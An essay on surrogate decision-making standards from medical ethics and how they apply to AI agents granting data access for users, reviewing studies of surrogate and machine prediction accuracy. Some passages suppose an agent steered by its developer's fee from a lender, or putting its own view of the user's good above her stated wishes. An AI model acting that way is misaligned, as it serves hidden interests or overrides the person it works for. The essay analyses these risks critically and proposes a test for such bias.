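The best interests standard rests on beneficence, the duty to do good to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has come to mean in practice what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. But what is best for a person can also depend on her own values, and English law takes these into account. *Can ‘Best Interests’ derail the trolley?*, a paper on patients in a vegetative state, calls the contrast between best interests and substituted judgment a "false dichotomy". It quotes Lady Hale, who said in *Aintree v James* that decision-makers should put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. However, in another English judgment, which *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* criticises, Mr Justice Baker insisted that the decision must rest on the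 person's interests and "not on what P would have decided".

The lender's offer is good for the borrower's finances and bad for her privacy, and the agent cannot tell which matters more without some theory of what makes a life go well. If well-being depends on how life feels, she should probably share her transactions, because she gains $460 and may never notice anyone reading them. If it depends on getting what she wants, the agent must again work out her preferences, and *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* warns that the best-interests standard then reduces to substituted judgment. If privacy is good for people whether or not they care about it, the agent may turn down a discount she would happily have taken.

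The first of these theories seems to leave out interests that don't depend on how life feels. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether the things a person cares about are realized. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a sailor wants his wooden boat preserved, and looking after it serves his interest even after he has died. If the borrower cares about not being watched, the lender's access harms a critical interest of hers even if she never feels any effect.

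*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) objects to AI systems representing a person's well-being as a single utility function, because that assumes she can trade every part of her life against every other on one scale. An agent that prices her privacy at $9.60 a month, roughly the value of the discount, makes this assumption. On the paper's account, a system assists someone only if it helps her advance plans and projects that matter to her while respecting her basic entitlements. A system that pursues some other idea of her good risks unjustified paternalism. This is a better test than the dollar figure, but to apply it the agent would have to know what an extra $460 would let her do and what she fears might happen to the data.

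In *JAMA* in 2010, Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed a compromise called substituted interests. The surrogate decides what is best for this particular patient, and treats her values and wishes as part of what is good for her. Phillips and Wendler give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who needs blood. On their reading, a surrogate using the model could approve a transfusion for a young man with decades to live but not for an old one, because the benefit of a longer life might outweigh the harm of violating his beliefs. Sulmasy and Snyder have complained that Phillips and Wendler misrepresent them. If Phillips and Wendler read the model correctly, an agent using it might refuse the lender for $460 and accept for $5,000. Many borrowers would be content with that, but not one who regards her privacy as a matter of principle. According to the trade report *Surrogate model focuses on substituted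 interests*, Sulmasy and Snyder thought the model's benefits for patients and surrogates still needed study.

A best-interests standard can also pass off other people's interests as the user's. Dresser argues that the *Quinlan* court credited a comatose woman with interests in privacy and bodily integrity that she could no longer have. In Dresser's view, these were the concerns of her family and of a public that disliked aggressive treatment. The borrower does have such interests, but an appeal to her interests can still hide someone else's. If the agent's developer earns a fee whenever a user shares data with a lender, the developer can truthfully say that sharing saves her money, and so hide its own interest in the fee.

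The strongest objection to the best-interests standard is that the borrower is a competent adult. Even Phillips and Wendler, who are willing to depart from an unconscious patient's probable choice, hold that others should respect a competent adult's decision when it is unwise or conflicts with her own values. Surrogates do not always defer to patients in this way. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Five would not use a tool that predicted the patient's preferences, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. An agent could easily do the same, particularly if its developers trained it to be helpful and left it to work out what helps.

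### Which of her preferences should count

The borrower has approved two requests for her bank data, but she has also said that she wants her spending kept private. She might reach a third view if she thought about the lender's offer for an hour. An agent that aims to choose as she would needs to know whether to match her past approvals, her stated preference or the view she would reach after reflection.

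Phillips and Wendler want surrogates to choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, which they call the endorsed life. This standard is the same as, or close to, following what the patient would choose on reflection. In their main example, a patient who always avoided needles needs intravenous antibiotics. If she avoided needles for religious reasons, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline. If she had a phobia that she regretted but could never overcome, her past refusals are no reason to decline. A surrogate who followed her predicted choice would refuse the antibiotics in both cases.

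The philosopher Daniel Brudney offers a rival view that gives more weight to what people actually do. He thinks substituted judgment should keep a patient's life authentic by continuing it as she lived it. Phillips and Wendler reply with the example of a man who loved his family but grew angry under stress, made medical decisions without regard to them, and apologised afterwards. Continuing his life as he lived it would mean ignoring his family again, and Phillips and Wendler see almost no value in that.

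An agent that learns only from clicks follows a crude version of Brudney's view. It would treat the borrower's two approvals as a pattern to continue, regardless of why she gave them. If she thinks that people who are owed money are entitled to see her finances, and meant her remark only for her friends, the approvals reflect her values and the agent has a good reason to accept. But she may have approved the budgeting app because "Agree" was the only large button on the screen, and been annoyed with herself that evening. That approval would then be a poor guide to her values, like the refusal of a needle by someone who wishes she were not afraid.

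The agent therefore needs evidence of how the user regards her past choices, which a log of those choices does not contain. Some of that evidence is easy to collect. For example, she may have revoked the app's access a week later, complained about the landlord, or told the agent to do the same next time. Users do revise their choices when they look at them again. Her recent views should also count for more than her old ones. Phillips and Wendler say that doctors treating a competent 60-year-old should go by the values he holds now, not those he held at 30.

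An agent that aims for what its user would choose on reflection also carries risks. Nobody can observe those choices as they can observe clicks, so the agent or its developer can attribute almost any opinion to her. *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, Phillips and Wendler's reply to critics, quotes a comment by Dresser, who doubts that the endorsed life approach changes much in practice because surrogates and clinicians respond to roughly the same concerns under either interpretation. That may be true of a daughter who has known her mother for fifty years and corrects for her mother's phobias without needing a theory, but a system trained on clicks will not make that correction unless its designers build it in.

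The agent should use its view of what the user would want on reflection to interpret evidence of her wishes, but not to overrule her. If the borrower tells the agent to share the data, it should do so, however sure it is that she would regret this on reflection, though it may tell her why it expects regret. Where she has given no answer, the agent should give less weight to approvals that she later reversed or complained about and more to those that she has stood by. If her remark and her approvals still conflict after that, as they do here, the agent has no honest way to choose between them.

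### Asking before predicting

Howard and colleagues quote a well-known formulation of substituted judgment, which has the surrogate imagine that the patient "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments". The agent can ask the borrower directly, because the borrower is conscious and the offer is open for three days.

One solution is to add a new step to the order, placing asking above predicting. The case for it depends on whether it matters more what decision gets made or who makes it, a question Shalowitz and colleagues raise about surrogates. If only the decision mattered, a perfect predictor would make asking pointless. But people generally want to make certain decisions themselves, and they can resent even a good decision made without them. Asking also removes the problems that prediction could not solve, because the borrower's answer establishes what she chose, and its authority does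 not depend on how well the agent knows her.

Asking the person also corrects misread instructions. Lawrence describes a nursing-home resident whose living will led staff to record that he did not want resuscitation. When he was taken to hospital with internal bleeding, he told the doctors that the record was wrong. He said he knew he was old, but he wanted the chance if the condition was treatable. One conversation with him settled the matter better than any surrogate could have.

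The risk that the user will give a bad answer does not justify skipping the question when much is at stake, though it is a serious objection to asking often or asking badly. If the agent interrupts her at work, she may tap "yes" to get rid of the message, and the agent will have replaced a careful prediction with the kind of click it had reason to distrust. She is entitled to decide hastily, but the agent has a duty to make a considered answer easy.

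For the lender's request, the agent could send her a message saying that sharing five years of transactions would save her about $460, and that she can have the loan without sharing them. Before sending it, the agent should find out whether she could withdraw access later and what would then happen to her rate. It should word the message carefully, because she might answer differently if it says "discount" rather than "surcharge". The agent could also let her give a fuller answer than yes or no. If she replies that lenders may see a year of statements once but may never have continuing access, she has answered this request and given the agent a proper instruction for the next one.

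However, the agent should not always ask her instead of predicting her choice. When she told it to handle routine requests, she decided not to spend her evenings on them, and an agent that consults her about each one disregards that decision. When a request resembles the choice of socks, in that her values favour neither answer and little depends on it, she loses almost nothing if the agent picks. The agent should ask when she has not clearly delegated the decision, when the evidence about her is contradictory, or when she could not easily undo a mistake. The lender's request meets all three conditions.

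If a user's rule clearly covers a request, the agent should apply it without asking her, unless something has changed that she could not have foreseen when she set the rule. If no rule clearly covers the request, the agent may act on a prediction of what she would choose, but only in matters she has delegated to it. Her instructions therefore take priority over predictions, as they do in medicine, but an answer she gives now takes priority over both.

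The best-interests standard changes more than the others when applied to AI agents. In medicine, surrogates use it when they don't know enough about the patient. An agent that doesn't know enough about its user can usually ask her, so it has much less need to rely on its own view of what is good for her. That view can still be a reason to speak up. If the borrower is about to share her data with a lender that has a record of selling customer data, the agent should warn her and then do as she says.

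If she doesn't reply within the three days, the agent should leave the data unshared, because wrongly sharing it would be much harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, which would cost her at most $460. This reason doesn't depend on predicting that she would refuse, though her remark about privacy weakly supports the same choice. The agent should also tell her what it did, since she can still accept or decline the loan at 11 per cent.

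### Loyalty as a limit on every standard

Suppose the lender pays the agent's developer $50 for each borrower who shares her transactions. The developer could then influence the agent's answer in ways that would look reasonable to someone checking it against the standard in use. The agent could read "keep my spending private" as a remark about friends, which is defensible. It could predict a yes from her two approvals, or judge that saving $460 is in her interest. If it asks her, it could mention the saving first and the monthly updates last.

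Medicine guards against this by considering who the surrogate is. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare*, which discusses decisions for prisoners, accepts that everyone has some conflicts of interest but asks that surrogates have as few fundamental ones as possible. Fundamental conflicts are those that could undermine a surrogate's commitment to the patient's directives, her probable choice or her interests. They matter under all three standards because each leaves the surrogate room for judgment. Dresser similarly criticized the courts, arguing that appeals to past wishes and to best interests had both let the concerns of families and society into decisions presented as being about the patient alone.

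A duty of loyalty, which the law already imposes on human agents, would rule out the developer's fee as a reason for any answer. It could not replace the other standards, because even a perfectly loyal agent would still need a way to determine whether the borrower prefers $460 or her privacy. Loyalty restricts what may influence the agent at every step of the order, whether it is interpreting her instructions, predicting her choice or asking her a question.

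A tester can check whether the developer's fee influences the agent without having to infer the agent's motives. The tester runs the agent on the same requests with and without the fee and compares the results. If the agent accepts more often with the fee, or words its question to the borrower differently, it fails the test, whichever standard it claims to follow. The test would miss a bias from training that persists when the fee is removed.

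An agent can be loyal to its user and still consider other people. Phillips and Wendler count the interests of a patient's family to the extent that the patient cared about them, as most people do. The borrower's statements record payments from her friends, who have not agreed to anything. If she would mind exposing them, she has her own reason to refuse, and the agent should raise it when it asks her. If she would not mind, her friends may still have a complaint. The three standards cannot resolve that complaint because they cover only what the agent owes her.

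## How accurately surrogates predict what patients want

An agent that uses substituted judgment has to predict what its user would have answered, so the standard is of little use if such predictions are often wrong. Medical researchers have tested surrogates' predictions for decades. Their questions mostly concern resuscitation and life support, which are very different from cookie banners and bank data, but the results show how hard it is to predict what another person would consent to, even after living with them for years.

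### How researchers measure accuracy

An unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, so researchers usually test surrogates on imaginary cases. They recruit people who can still decide for themselves, each with a relative or friend who might one day speak for them. The patient and surrogate read the same scenario separately. The patient says whether she would want a treatment, and the surrogate predicts her answer. Surrogate accuracy is the share of predictions that match. In a scenario quoted by Shalowitz and colleagues, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. After a few months, the doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The patient and surrogate are asked whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

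Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted about 68 per cent of the time. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which produced 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

The two most popular remedies did not improve accuracy. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates. The 68 per cent figure may overstate how accurate surrogates are in real hospitals, where relatives have to absorb the medical facts while frightened and grieving.

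Later studies have mostly found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, most of which tested how well surrogates knew a patient's preferences or values. Median accuracy was 71 per cent, and about half of the results were between 64 and 75 per cent.

Five of the dementia studies did link planning or talking in advance to better predictions. In one, a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. This does not prove the conversation helped, since families who talk about dying may understand each other better anyway. In a much larger study of 2,750 couples, discussion reduced how often surrogates were unsure of the patient's wishes, but not how often they were wrong about them.

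In one experiment in the review, which had only 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted what their own patients wanted, compared with a third of those who only heard the disease described. With so few pairs, this is at best a hint, but it suggests that some errors arise because the patient and surrogate picture different conditions, rather than because the surrogate misjudges the patient's values.

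Surrogates also tend to overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with those of their partners. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. They averaged 1.9 correct answers on three questions about medical treatment. Those who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well did get about half a question more right than those who felt they did not. But 42 per cent of the confident group were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

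### Why raw agreement misleads

Howard and colleagues compare surrogates' scores with the 50 per cent that random guessing would produce. That comparison is too easy when most patients want the same thing, because a surrogate can then score well without knowing anything about the patient in front of her. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

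Kappa is 1 when two sets of answers always match, 0 when they match as often as chance would produce, and negative when they match less often than that.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, and the companions the patients named as surrogates. In the first scenario, the patient has had a stroke and can have either a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Both people chose the drug in 191 pairs, both refused it in one, and they disagreed in the other eight. Observed agreement was therefore 192 out of 200, or 0.96.

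Of the 200 patients, 195 chose the drug, as did 195 of the surrogates. If the surrogates' 195 yeses were assigned at random, both members of a pair would say yes with probability 0.975 × 0.975, or about 0.9506, and both would say no with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.0006. The expected agreement is the sum of these, about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

Only five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates identified one of them. The other 195 would have accepted it, so a stranger who assumed that everybody wants treatment would have been right about all of them. The same pattern appears in all four scenarios. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the score someone would get by always choosing the most common answer among patients.

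| Choice offered to the patient | Pairs that agreed | Kappa | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| Drug or a conventional clinical trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| Drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

An adaptive trial shifts more patients to whichever treatment is doing better as results come in. Patients were fairly evenly divided about joining one, so neither answer was a safe guess, and surrogates predicted their choices no better than chance. Yet the surrogates' average certainty that they had matched the patient fell only from 8.4 out of 10 in the first scenario to 7.5 in the last. The comparison in the table is slightly unfair to surrogates because they couldn't have known in advance which answer would be most common, although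 most people could have guessed it for the first scenario.

When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches can bring kappa close to zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Bryant and colleagues therefore think kappa understates how well their surrogates did, and they also report a statistic called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the first scenario, the estimate is about 5 per cent under AC1 and 95 per cent under kappa, and the resulting AC1 score is 0.96.

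The 96 per cent figure measures how often patients would get the treatment they prefer. Kappa is a better guide to whether surrogates can recognise an unusual patient, and the errors in each direction are better still. In the conventional trial, surrogates would have kept out 34 of the 43 patients who wanted to join and enrolled 18 of the 157 who did not. These errors correspond to an AI agent wrongly refusing and wrongly granting consent, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them.

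Among the Swiss couples, about 95 per cent of people said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if an accident or illness left them incapacitated with little hope of recovery. Partners predicted the answer correctly 81 per cent of the time, so simply assuming that everyone would forgo treatment would have been more accurate. Most of the remaining partners chose "I have no idea", which is honest but would leave a doctor without guidance.

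### What surrogates do instead of predicting

A surrogate may choose differently from the patient because they mispredict what the patient would want, or because they predict it correctly but decide something else. Researchers using the usual study design cannot always tell which happened, because in some studies they ask surrogates to predict the patient's choice and in others they ask them to choose for the patient.

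Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, measured separately what people choose for a partner and what they predict the partner would choose. They recruited 153 people in Britain who were in romantic relationships and described life-threatening illnesses with a burdensome treatment. If the treatment worked, the patient would return to her current health. If it failed, she would be left bedbound or permanently unaware. Without it, she would die. The researchers lowered the chance of success in steps from 90 to 10 per cent to find the point at which each participant stopped accepting the treatment. Participants chose for themselves, chose on behalf of their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

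On average, participants predicted that their partner would stop treatment at about the same point as they would for themselves. This is projection, in which a surrogate assumes the patient wants what the surrogate would want. But when deciding for their partner, participants accepted treatment with a chance of success about five percentage points lower than the minimum they had predicted the partner would accept. They therefore chose to keep their partner alive in cases where they had predicted the partner would decline treatment.

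Discussing the subject with their partner made participants feel that they knew the partner's wishes. This feeling made them more confident in their decisions but did not bring those decisions closer to their predictions of those wishes. Older participants and those in longer relationships followed their predictions more closely. The study did not include the partners' own answers, so it cannot show whether the predictions were right.

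Surrogates have understandable reasons for departing from their own predictions of what a patient would want. In a 2020 study of older couples, Batteux and colleagues found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Other surrogates have told interviewers that they feel responsible for keeping the patient alive, or that they do not want to lose the patient. Some put the patient's best interests first on principle, as five relatives did in Howard and colleagues' interviews. A test of substituted judgment counts all of these decisions as errors when they differ from the patient's choice, even though a surrogate who saves her husband's life against her own prediction has not misunderstood what she was asked to do.

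Surrogates who project their own preferences onto a relative can still predict correctly, because relatives often think alike. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, measured how much of surrogates' accuracy comes from projection. At a hospital in Riyadh, 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the surrogate's own ranking and at 0.42 with the relative's real one. After the researchers removed the part that surrogates could have got right by describing themselves, the correlation with the relative's real ranking fell to 0.26.

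More than a third of the surrogates' success came from shared views, and the rest reflected some knowledge of the particular person. Projecting one's own views onto a patient works only when the patient resembles the surrogate, and the surrogate may not know whether she does. Siblings agreed 67 per cent of the time on which treatment outcomes the patient would find acceptable, compared with 55 per cent for spouses and 35 per cent for parents and children, so the formally closest relative was not the best judge. The participants were mostly healthy and averaged 35 years old, so the ranking might differ among people actually facing these decisions.

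### Predicting from other people's answers

If surrogates often report their own wishes instead of the patient's, a prediction based on what most people want might be just as accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a deliberately crude rule based on American opinion surveys. In one survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she doesn't want it otherwise.

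The researchers applied the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail. It matched patients' answers in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are well above the overall 68 per cent, probably because the usable scenarios were easier ones about familiar conditions such as coma. When a scenario described the patient's chances only in words like "unlikely", the researchers had to decide whether the wording was positive or negative, which gave them some freedom in applying their own rule.

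The rule uses no information about the patient except her medical prospects, yet people who had known her for years were no more accurate. The rule and the surrogates can still make different errors. The rule is wrong about every patient who wants to live on in a coma, while some of those patients' relatives would have known, so a method that combined the two might outperform both.

Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a full proposal in 2014, which they called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the large surveys it would need, covering people's age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, together with their answers to many medical scenarios. Software would then use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely a new patient was to want a treatment. If 90 per cent of people like the patient would refuse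 antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia, her doctors would have strong evidence that she would refuse them too.

Critics objected that software predicting a patient's wishes from traits such as her age or religion uses the wrong kind of information. They argued that respecting her autonomy means acting on her own values and reasons, and that her age or religion is not one of those reasons. The objection would apply even if the software predicted her wishes more accurately than her husband did.

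### Predictors trained on the patient's own words

In reply, a group of bioethicists proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, which would be a large language model trained further on material by or about the patient so that its predictions reflected what she had written and chosen. Its supporters liken it to a "digital psychological twin". Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the published criticisms and report that no full prototype exists yet.

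One technical criticism is that language models can give different answers to the same question when someone rewords it politely or changes a term that should not matter. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that framing affects people too. They also concede that nobody can fully validate a P4, since the patient whose wishes it predicts cannot confirm them, but the same is true of a husband's prediction. They suggest testing it on hypothetical scenarios, as researchers test surrogates, and on people about to lose capacity. Researchers could compare the model's predictions with what those people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards.

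Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which people come to know through relationships and shared stories, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues answer that whether a model can do this depends on what "understanding" means, and that patients do not always reach their preferences by reasoning. The second answer is better. If a patient has always hated hospitals for no reason she could name, a model that has picked up her dislike from her messages has not missed any reasoning behind it.

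*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence of what she wanted, people can use that evidence without building a model of her, and if they don't, the model has nothing relevant to learn from. This underrates the cases in between. The evidence may be scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read, and together those messages may favour one answer even if none of them mentions resuscitation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can extract such evidence.

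Errors also differ in how serious they are and whom they affect. The asymmetry that the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Cruzan* applies to predictors too. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) therefore proposes that developers penalise a model more heavily for wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation than for the opposite mistake. In American hospitals, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of a history of mistrust. A model trained on these records could mistake that mistrust for a preference. If its developers forced the predicted rates to be equal, the model could instead erase a real difference in values.

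Patients' preferences also change, which limits how accurate any predictor, human or artificial, can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to foresee. A model that perfectly reproduces a patient's answer this year will be wrong next year if she changes her mind. Some of what accuracy studies count as surrogate error may therefore be the patient's own inconsistency.

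### Tests of machine predictors

The first working predictor came from a team that included Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

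Among the couples Meier and colleagues studied, who took part in the same Swiss survey, 63 per cent wanted resuscitation. Predicting yes for everyone would therefore have been right about 63 per cent of the time, and the models' data about individuals added only perhaps seven or eight percentage points. The models are also only a partial test of the P4, because they were conventional statistical models trained on survey answers, not language models trained on a patient's own writing.

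Language models have achieved similar accuracy. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a sample of choices between hypothetical treatments and asked it to predict further choices. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. The model did better when the treatments differed in more obvious ways.

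Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the earlier result of about 70 per cent came from predicting average choices, using data in which patients' preferences were alike. They say it remains unclear whether language models can predict the choices of individuals who differ. Kappa revealed the same problem in the stroke study, since a model can learn what most patients want and still be wrong about a patient who wants something else.

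The highest figure comes from a prototype tested with 15 participants and should be interpreted with care. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built an agent on GPT-4o to speak for people who could no longer decide about resuscitation. Participants first told it which activities they valued, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they made their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their choices and comments shaped the agent's next recommendation.

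Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind after reading its reasons. The agent matched people's initial choices in only 56 cases, or about 75 per cent. The higher figure therefore measures agreement after an explanation, which combines accurate prediction with persuasion. Only the lower figure is relevant to an incapacitated patient, because she cannot consider the agent's reasons and change her mind.

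The lower figure is still respectable. Participants were more evenly divided than the stroke patients, and their listed choices give a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.5, far higher than any in the stroke study. But the agent had the advantage of asking people about their values immediately beforehand, and a test of 15 volunteers answering five questions about one treatment cannot establish how well it would do elsewhere. It also erred more often toward treatment, since in 13 of the 19 mismatches it recommended resuscitation to someone who had declined it.

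### Whether low accuracy defeats the standard

People who object that surrogates are often wrong already accept that the patient's own choice is the right target. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes this clear by dividing substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that people should act on the answer. Accuracy studies show that surrogates often get the factual question wrong. This is a reason to look for better predictors, but not to reject the moral claim, which critics dispute on philosophical grounds.

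The standard is still partly open to criticism, though. It matters most when reasonable patients disagree, because when nearly all of them want the same treatment, doctors can simply provide it. Yet surrogates in the stroke study did worst on these contested choices, and so far machine predictors have beaten them only modestly. When the best available prediction is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, it gives a surrogate almost no reason to choose one option over the other, and she must rely on something else, such as the patient's welfare or the harm each mistake would do.

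Patients care about who decides for them as well as how accurately. Howard and colleagues cite several studies in which most patients preferred their loved ones to decide for them. The preference is especially strong among African Americans, who more often suspect that the health system will restrict their care. An earlier survey found that most patients would also support a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The two findings are compatible if patients want their families to decide with better information.

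Of the 26 experienced surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed, 21 liked the idea of a predictor on the same condition. "Two heads are better than one," one said. But the surrogates thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, including whether to consult the software. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises a related worry, that a predictor accurate enough to be treated as the final authority on what the patient wants might oblige families and doctors to follow it, even when they thought another choice would be better for the patient.

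Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that a competent person could settle such disputes beforehand by stating in her advance directive whether she would rather have a named relative or a predictor decide for her. Many people would presumably choose the relative even if they knew that the predictor was more accurate, because they trust him or want him to have a say. A patient may forgive her husband a wrong guess because she wanted him to decide. She has no such reason to forgive an AI agent, so the case for letting it decide for her depends much more on its accuracy.

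## How accurately AI agents predict their users' data choices

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents predict their users' responses to data requests, much as clinical researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' choices in medical scenarios. Data choices suit this design better than decisions about resuscitation because people make them all the time, so the software can learn from earlier answers, and because the person can comment on the predictions afterwards.

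### Predicting from past decisions

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 tasks, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and the data the assistant would pass on to complete them. For each piece of data, participants chose one of four answers: always share it, share it but ask me next time, don't share it but ask me next time, or never share it.

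The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. The first, OpenAI's language model o3-mini, predicts a participant's next decision from their demographic details, attitudes and earlier decisions. The second uses collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems, to find participants who gave similar answers and use those answers to fill in the ones a person is missing. The language model receives the filter's highest-confidence recommendations as extra examples.

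The combined predictor matched participants' answers 85.1 per cent of the time. Participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that granted every request would have scored 69.3 per cent. The predictor wrongly granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that participants refused (about 350) and wrongly refused 14.8 per cent of those they granted (about 780).

Most of this success depended on the user's history. Without any past decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly lower than that of a program that always says yes. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because it caught about 69 per cent of refusals, while a program that always says yes would catch none. Adding decisions from one to four past tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7 per cent. A single task could involve several pieces of data, so four tasks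 gave the model more than four decisions to learn from.

The 85.1 per cent figure excludes more than half of participants' answers, because Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8 per cent of requests and "never share" for 10.7 per cent. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask next time. An agent in real use would also receive these requests, and the right response to them is to ask the user.

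*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) reanalyses the same data with a different label. It counts "always share" as permission for automatic sharing and the other three answers as no permission, even though many participants who gave those answers would have shared the data if asked. On the averages above, this changes the most common answer from yes to no, and a program that never shared automatically would be right about two thirds of the time. Compared with Wu and colleagues' label, this one is a better measure of whether the agent may act alone and a worse measure of what the user would choose.

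The predictor also worked much better for some people than for others. It was right every time for 12.7 per cent of participants, but its accuracy averaged 69.7 per cent for the fifth it predicted worst. Its accuracy for one person was only 49 per cent. That person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about shopping, finance or social life, and the model kept applying the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

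Like surrogates, the AI did worst where people disagree. It predicted every decision about hobbies correctly but only 59.1 per cent of those about payment details. Most of its mistakes on payment details were wrong refusals. It turned down 87.5 per cent of the requests that participants had allowed, which would make it hard for an agent to pay for a hotel, for example.

### Predicting from what users say about themselves

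A new user has no history, so a designer might ask her to describe her preferences instead. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tried this with smartphone permissions. They asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to write a short privacy statement about matters such as how they weigh privacy against convenience. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether various apps could use their camera, contacts, location and so on.

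The researchers first gave the requests to six language models without the statements. Depending on the model, the answers matched the majority's choice on 75 to 86 per cent of the 111 different requests. They matched individuals' choices less often, at 66.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 67.4 per cent for Mistral Medium 3. Always refusing would have matched about 56 per cent of individuals' choices. For one participant, Mistral's answers matched only 27 per cent of the time.

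Adding the privacy statements raised agreement with individuals to about 70 per cent for both models. The average gain was small, but agreement rose by as much as 55 points for some participants and fell by as much as 33 for others. Statements helped most when they were strong and matched the person's decisions, as with someone who wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs." They lowered agreement when people described themselves as relaxed about their data but refused most requests, or the reverse.

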